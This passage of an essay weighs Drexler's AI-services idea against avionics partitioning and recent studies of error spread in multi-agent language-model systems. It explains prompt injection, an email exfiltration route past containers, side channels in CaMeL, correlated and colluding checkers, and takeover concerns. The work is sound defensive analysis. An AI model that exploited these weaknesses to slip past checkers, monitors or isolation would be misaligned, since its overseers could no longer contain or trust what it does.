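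The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to the stronger claim in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), where he paraphrases Drexler as saying that powerful AI is safer when broken into many specific services, because there is little risk that a system with a narrow task will take over the world to achieve it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, says Drexler claims that modularity leads to combined systems that aren't dangerously agentic, meaning they don't pursue goals in dangerous ways.

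Both statements concern what an AI system might try to do. A translator that confuses "at most" with "at least" isn't trying to do anything. None of these three writers claims that separate services would by themselves confine such errors. Readers may infer this from Drexler's work because the same features, such as narrow tasks and clear interfaces, seem to help with both problems.

### Would the services stay separate?

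Some critics doubted that developers would keep the boundaries. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects modular systems to come first and integrated ones to replace them once developers have enough data and computing power. He points to computer vision and language processing, where training one network on a whole task had worked better than dividing the task by hand.

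In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. His example is writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also expects services that need similar abilities to merge, because one system would be more efficient. He thinks it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

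Hanson replies with an analogy to business. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to grow that large. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs tight coordination or is hard to define in a contract, and to buy the rest. Hanson thinks the critics give too little weight to this history and to the difficulty of building large software systems without internal structure.

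Later developments partly support both sides. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but large language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He added that developers still adapt these models to particular roles through further training and prompts (the instructions and context they give a model). The roles remain separate, but many now use the same kind of model, and often the same model.

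General models weaken one of Drexler's 2019 arguments. He expected skills far from a service's task to be "reliably absent", so that a translation system, for example, would be unable to guide a vehicle. But if developers build a translator by prompting a general model, the model keeps its other skills. Drexler still favours structure, and argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people can steer very capable AI through structured workflows without autonomous agents.

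Integrated modular avionics also puts separate roles on shared machinery. To contain faults, avionics engineers try to meet four conditions: they know every resource the functions share, something enforces limits on access to each one, they specify and check every permitted channel, and failures are independent where safety depends on it. They don't assume that faults will stay within a function just because it has its own name and task.

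### Knowing what the services share

In the factory, the translator, planner and checker might share a base model, the general model developers used to make all three. They might also share training data, a memory where they store notes, and tools such as a database or a program that orders parts. The memory and tools are fairly easy to list, because someone has to connect them.

Training is harder to account for. Drexler recommends pooling data from many copies of a system to develop upgrades centrally. This can improve every copy, but it also creates a path between services that a diagram of their messages would not show. If developers train the next planner on records of past jobs, a translation error in those records could affect the new planner long after the original job.

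A commenter on Shah's summary describes a closer connection, in which several services, including text classifiers, a keyboard auto-corrector and a translator, use one language service and send it information about their errors so that it can improve. Shah replies that the shared representation (the language service's internal way of encoding text) would become harder for people to interpret and would tie the services more closely together. Such a system may not be composable in DO-297's sense, because an adjustment that helps the auto-corrector could change the translator's output and invalidate the translator's earlier tests, even though the two never exchange messages.

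A customer may be unable to list everything that models from outside suppliers share. Two companies' models may have been trained on the same web pages, and the customer may have no way to find out. Engineers have the same difficulty with multicore processors whose manufacturers keep the details confidential.

### Enforcing the limits

Ordinary computer security can enforce limits on memory and tools regardless of what the model produces. The factory's operating system can deny the translator access to the planner's notes, and a pump controller can reject commands from all three services.

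An instruction in the planner's prompt not to change pump settings is much weaker, because it relies on the planner to follow it correctly, and the planner's mistakes are what the rule is supposed to contain. Clementine's watchdog routine may have had the same weakness, since it ran on the computer it was meant to guard.

No comparable mechanism divides the inside of a base model. Some language models contain specialised sections, called experts, and use different ones for different text. Drexler expects the best divisions of this kind to be "soft", and says developers would choose them for efficiency and effectiveness, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part". An ARINC 653 partition, by contrast, exists to restrict what its application can do.

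A service's ability to call other services also needs limits. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, worries that services essential for safety might appear only after the simpler services they depend on, and that access to those simpler services would be hard to limit in the meantime. Shah agrees. Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system uses. For example, a system that organises food production could trigger a warning if it started using services for making neurotoxins. Such monitoring might catch a dangerous plan but not a bad translation, because the planner is supposed to use the translator.

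### Checking what passes between services

Suppose the German manual says that the pump's pressure must be at most 40 bar, and the translator writes "at least 40 bar". The planner tells the mechanics to set the pump to 45 bar. The checker approves the instructions because they agree with the translation.

Every message in this example arrived on time, in the right format and through a permitted channel. Giving each service its own computer, memory and base model would have made the factory's partitioning perfect by Rushby's comparison with separate computers, but it would not have stopped the translator's error from spreading. Physical separation did not contain the error on Qantas flight 72 either, where a separate unit sent false angles to the flight control computers.

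The receiver therefore has to check the content, which is harder for text than for most flight data. A flight computer can reject an altitude outside the aircraft's range, but a similar check can't catch "at least 40 bar" where the manual means "at most 40 bar", because both are valid English. The designers could have the translator return the limit in separate fields for the number, the unit and "maximum" or "minimum", so that an ordinary program could compare it with the pump's rated pressure. This works well for a few critical values, but much of a manual can't be reduced to such fields.

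Competition may also push developers towards channels that people can't read. Ngo argues that interfaces designed for human understanding would perform much worse than those that systems learn in training. Drexler's partial answer is to train another network to detect whether an unreadable message contains a particular kind of information. In the factory, such a network might show that a message is about pressure, but not whether the pressure is correct.

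### Making failures independent

Drexler's case for using several checkers depends heavily on the checkers differing from one another. He calls diversity among AI systems "essential to providing independent checks". He also lists similarity, including shared histories and objectives, among the things that make collusion easier. Similar checkers can also fail together without colluding, if a gap in their shared base model makes them all miss the same error.

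Here is an example with invented numbers. Each checker misses 10 per cent of wrong instructions. In one case the misses are independent, so the chance that n checkers all miss an error is 0.1ⁿ. In the other, the base model has a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of wrong instructions, and every checker misses those. Each checker misses the remaining errors independently, with a probability of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053, which keeps its total at 10 per cent. The chance that all n miss an error is then

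0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ

| Number of checkers | All miss the error, if independent | All miss the error, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With three checkers, the shared blind spot makes a missed error about 50 times as likely. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring the chance of a missed error below 5 per cent. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem, because each misses 10 per cent of errors with or without the blind spot. The developers would have to give all the checkers the same wrong instructions and count how often they fail together.

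In 2023 Drexler pointed out that developers can make models more diverse through training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and prompts. These methods probably aren't equally helpful. A new prompt may help a checker catch something it would have missed, but it doesn't change what the base model has learned. Using another developer's model seems better, although it may have been trained on some of the same data. Even separate development teams can share a mistake, as the flawed specification behind Qantas flight 72 showed.

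The checker in the factory has a simpler problem: it reads only the translation. Even a perfect checker can't detect a translation error without the German manual or some other information about the pump.

### What engineering could add

A supporter of AI services could reply that developers can build services to meet these conditions. They can give each service its own memory, control access to tools from outside the model, use fixed formats for critical values, and choose checkers with different base models. They can also freeze a service so the version they test is the version that runs. The history of integrated modular avionics supports this reply, because shared flight computers became acceptable through similar work. But then this engineering would contain the errors, and dividing the work into services would be only the first step.

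Another reply is that a boundary at least provides a place to check for errors. Hanson notes that Drexler and his critics seem to agree that the inside of a service is harder to see and control than its interfaces. If one large model read the German manual and wrote the work instructions, its mistaken reading of the pressure limit might never appear as a separate sentence. With a separate translator, the factory can keep a record of the translation, compare it with the original, or send the same page to another company's translator. Ngo doubts many of Drexler's predictions but considers systems made of modular, bounded parts worth studying, including how they might be more dangerous than the alternatives.

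Developers would also have to keep using the checks after they became inconvenient. Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, on how services might cure cancer. Drexler would have people divide that goal into narrower ones and verify each, which McCluskey thinks might delay a cure by hours or by months. McCluskey couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use a general agent instead, but he found the cancer example unsettlingly close to one. Ngo expects significant pressure to reduce human involvement for efficiency. A company could respond by keeping its services separate and removing only the people who check what passes between them.

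## Resource isolation and semantic isolation in AI agent systems, 2023 to 2026

Drexler did not claim that boundaries alone would confine errors, and in 2019 few systems existed on which to test the idea. Developers have since built many multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents (language models that use tools such as web search and work in many steps) divide up a task and pass their results to one another, usually as text. Researchers can now measure how often one agent's mistake ends up in another's work.

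Resource isolation keeps one component from touching another's memory, files, processor time, network access or credentials. Semantic isolation keeps one component from corrupting another's decisions with false, misleading or instruction-bearing content. In aircraft, ARINC 653 partitions provide resource isolation, and range limits, voting and other checks in the functions that receive data provide some semantic isolation.

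### A wrong figure from a well-behaved container

Suppose a city wants a briefing on replacing the water meters in its 340,000 households. A research service looks up the figures and a drafting service writes the text. The research service runs in a container, an operating system feature that gives a program its own files and limits its memory, processor time and network access. It swaps two digits in the household count and sends the drafting service 430,000.

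| Check | Limit | What the research service did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 GB | Used 1.2 GB | Pass |
| Processor time | 60 seconds | Used 20 seconds | Pass |
| Network | Statistics office's website only | Visited that website | Pass |
| Files | Its own folder only | Wrote to its own folder | Pass |
| Message format | Whole number, unit and year | Sent "430,000", "households", "2025" | Pass |

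The drafting service multiplies the number by €150 a meter and reports a cost of €64.5 million instead of the correct €51 million. Another service copies the total into a press release. A checking service compares the press release with the briefing, finds that they agree, and approves both.

Separate computers would not have helped, just as a separate sensor unit did not help on Qantas flight 72. The container is still useful, because if the research service had crashed or filled its disk, the drafting service could have kept running and reported that a figure was missing.

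Containers also depend on correct settings, much as partitions depend on their configuration tables. Anthropic (2026) reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated tests of its models to the internet.

### Why text is harder to check than a sensor reading

A range limit could not catch the error in the pump manual, and it is little better at catching a wrong number such as 430,000 households. If the city has 850,000 residents, that figure gives about 2.0 people per household and the correct one gives 2.5, both of which are ordinary for a city. Rate limits work for an aircraft's altitude, which can change only so fast, but they don't help here because one statement in a report doesn't limit how different the next can be.

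Errors in text also change form as they spread. The press release might give only the €64.5 million, so a search for "430,000" would find nothing. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a false claim as adopted if an agent's conclusion depends on it, whether or not the agent repeats it. That is the right definition, but applying it requires judging what the text means, which is never necessary at an aircraft's data port.

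The other difficulty is that text can carry instructions as well as data. When a flight control program reads an altitude from a port, it stores the number in a variable, and no value can rewrite the program unless the program has a bug. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has looked up as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give documents less authority, but the model has no equivalent of a processor's user mode to enforce the difference.

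A model may follow a sentence in a web page as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection and is usually deliberate, but the same confusion can happen by accident. For example, a maintenance manual might tell technicians to delete the old records before continuing, and an agent asked only to summarise the manual might delete them.

### How errors spread between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They identified 14 types of failure and grouped them into poor specification, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of results. In one example, a chess program passed review because it compiled, although nobody had checked that it followed the rules of chess. They also found that standard message formats did not fix the misunderstandings.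 The format check in the water meter example has the same limitation.

How developers arrange agents makes a difference. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and total computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, covering finance, web browsing, planning, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. In the independent team, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The other three teams used a central coordinator that checked the work, a debate among equals, or a mixture of both.

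| Arrangement | Average success rate | Error amplification, estimated from records of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column is easy to misread. It estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The independent agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of

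63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18

By the same calculation, the other teams' ratios are all close to 1. Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance after they accounted for other differences, such as coordination overhead.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, the team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent, because the agents could study revenue, costs and markets separately. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Boundaries between agents seem to help most where the work already divides neatly, as Ngo suggested in his comments on Drexler.

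#### When a false claim grows or dies out

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent that reads the claim in another agent's message adopts it with probability β. An agent that has adopted it drops it again with probability δ in each round of messages. If every agent reads k others, and few have adopted the claim so far, the number of agents relying on it multiplies in each round by about

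1 − δ + βk

When four agents each read the other three, k = 3. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 if δ is 0.2, so the claim spreads, and 0.9 if δ is 0.4, so it dies out. Designers can therefore slow the spread of an error by having fewer agents read each message or by making agents better at noticing mistakes.

Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in working systems and fitted this model to the results. The best-fitting values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents almost never dropped the claim. By the end, between 82 and 100 per cent of the agents were relying on it, depending on the layout. The researchers planted these claims so that they could trace them, and agents might correct ordinary errors more often.

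Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report a more encouraging result from 500 experiments with chains of two or three agents, in which each agent revised the text of those before it. They scored hallucination (false or unsupported claims) from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6 per cent of the hallucinated claims they received and made 7.3 per cent worse. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents also removed or distorted true claims.

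The fall in hallucination may be due to the order of the models rather than to correction by later agents. The three models' average scores match the averages for the three positions in the chain to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. GPT-5.3 had the highest hallucination score and LLaMA-3-70B the lowest, so the score might have fallen even if the later agents had failed to correct the earlier ones. Running the same chains in reverse order would help separate the two explanations.

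Scoring is another source of error in this kind of research. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the researchers gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport. If another agent warned that the booking was for the wrong airport, the AI judge could count the warning as a hallucination because it mentioned that airport. The agent would then be scored as having spread an error that it had in fact contained.

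An error saved in shared memory can persist after the exchange that produced it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims, retrieve them later and treat them as established premises. If the city's services save the 430,000 figure in a common database, next year's briefing may rely on it even if the developers have replaced the research service.

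### Checkers that miss the same errors

The obvious remedy is to add more checkers. How much they help depends on the correlation ρ between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. If each of two checkers misses a share p of errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For checkers that each miss 10 per cent, this gives:

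| Correlation | Errors both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches less than half of what the first one missed. If the two were independent, it would catch nine-tenths. (The factory's checkers with a shared blind spot had a correlation of about 0.47.)

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

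Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement might come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the true answer would then count as sharing an error. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which could explain some of the agreement too, but a checker that picks the same wrong option as the model it checks would still miss the error.

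The same study shows that a model grading another model's answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. The grader therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are close to "a single oracle with noise". That figure probably overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistaken belief. The models are also old by late-2026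 standards.

Later work supports the general finding. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one. Weaker models in the panel probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

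#### An old experiment with new programmers

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system chooses each answer by a vote among the versions. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers at two universities and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

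In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

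Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. The same mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs by agents from several developers.

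Voting still helped on average. Single programs failed on a mean of 387 inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on a mean of 131. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program mean, and voting is good at removing a single outlier. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. If two of the three programs contained it, they outvoted the correct one, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

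A broader study reached a similar conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. To decide whether two programs failed together too often, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 10 tests out of 100, the expected number is

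10 × 10 / 100 = 1

so six shared failures would be strong evidence of a common cause.

Groups of five programs that voted on the answer solved 91 per cent of problems, compared with 88 per cent for single programs. This gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When a single model wrote all five programs, the share fell below 30 per cent. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, which supports the earlier suspicion that a new prompt does little to make a checker independent.

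A second model is worth having, but a different kind of checker, such as an ordinary program that looks up the original figure, is likely to add more.

### Traits that pass through training data

Training can link services that exchange no messages. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one such case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers the teacher produced. The student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though the numbers contained no reference to cats.

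A content filter would have been little use because the numbers contained nothing for it to find. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. That is another reason to build important checkers on different models.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small set of added values and leaving the original model unchanged. If so, developers could avoid the effect by choosing another training method. Whether LoRA explains the effect is hard to check for some of the original experiments because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

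These experiments concern general traits such as preferences. They don't show that a particular false figure, such as the number of households, can pass from one model to another in this way.

### Designs that restrict meaning as well as access

A container limits which tools an agent can use, but it usually doesn't check what the agent is using them for. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of email. If a container allows an agent to send email at all, a misled agent can still put private information into an ordinary-looking message, because both the program and the connection are permitted.

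CaMeL, a design published in 2025, controls what each piece of data may influence. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to keep untrusted text away from the model that can act, and have a second model that can't act read it instead.

Suppose a city official asks the system to find the number of households in a file, work out the cost of new meters and email it to the finance director. It would work like this:

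1. The planning model reads only the official's request. It writes a short program with steps to open the file, extract a number, multiply it by 150 and send the result.
2. The reading model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks a written policy, for example that the recipient's address must come from the official or the city's own directory.

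If the file contains an instruction to send the email to a different address, the planning model never receives it and the reading model can't act on it. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack, much as a kernel enforces memory limits whatever the application does.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style work, with its security guarantee in force. The same system without the defence completed 84 per cent. Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because an agent has to read a document before it can choose its next step.

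The guarantee covers which actions the system takes and where data may go, but not whether the data are true. If the reading model wrongly returns 430,000, the interpreter will correctly record that the number came from the statistics office's file, multiply it by 150 and send an incorrect cost to the intended recipient.

CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted version of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that some of the language's features make it difficult to prove where information can flow. For example, an error can change which step runs next, which can reveal private data. If a program stops only when a private value is above 100, anyone who sees it stop learns that the value is above 100, even though no message contained it.

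#### Typed outputs

Another design restricts what a service can put in its messages. If the research service may return only a whole number between 0 and 1,000,000, its reply cannot contain a sentence that the drafting service could interpret as an instruction. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a number in this range carries at most about 20, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million.

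Allowing a service to send only a number protects strongly against stray instructions, and ordinary software can enforce the limit. The protection against false content is weak, because 430,000 is as valid a whole number as 340,000. The limit can also remove information that would have exposed a mistake. If a file explains that its total includes holiday homes, the service can't pass on that warning. Designers could add a field for each caveat they foresee, but they won't foresee all of them.

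#### Keeping track of sources

Records of where information came from can also help detect false content. If the research service has to send the file name, table and row along with the number, an ordinary program can open the file, see that the cell contains 340,000 rather than the number sent, and reject the message. This check catches copying errors reliably and with little computation, but it can't catch a mistake in the file or a bad conclusion that the service drew from several correct figures.

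Source records also stop a system from counting the same evidence twice. They would have shown that the totals in the briefing and the press release came from the same message, so their agreement was not evidence that they were correct.

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that tracks claims from message to message and intervenes when a doubtful one starts to spread. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs, without changing how the agents were connected. That is a large improvement on systems in which nearly every agent adopted the claim, but the claim still reached the final result in up to about one run in nine.

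Trust labels become less useful as information mixes. A cautious rule gives each result the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. If the drafting service reads nine trusted documents and one untrusted web page, the whole briefing becomes untrusted, and so does every document based on it. After a few steps the system may need a person to approve almost everything, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day are unlikely to read each one carefully. A less cautious rule would require fewer approvals but let more errors through. Narrow, typed messages reduce the problem because the drafting service can mark one number as untrusted without marking the rest of the page the same way.

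### What aviation regulators ask of learned components

Aviation regulators expect more than partitioning for a component that learned its behaviour from data. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks applicants to define the component's intended operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. Applicants must keep the two datasets separate and provide evidence that the component will perform well on inputs it has never seen. In service, a monitor should detect inputs outside the defined conditions. The paper also asks for explanations suited to the component's users, and for other safeguards where some risk remains. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service, because tests done before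 approval may no longer describe a system that has since changed.
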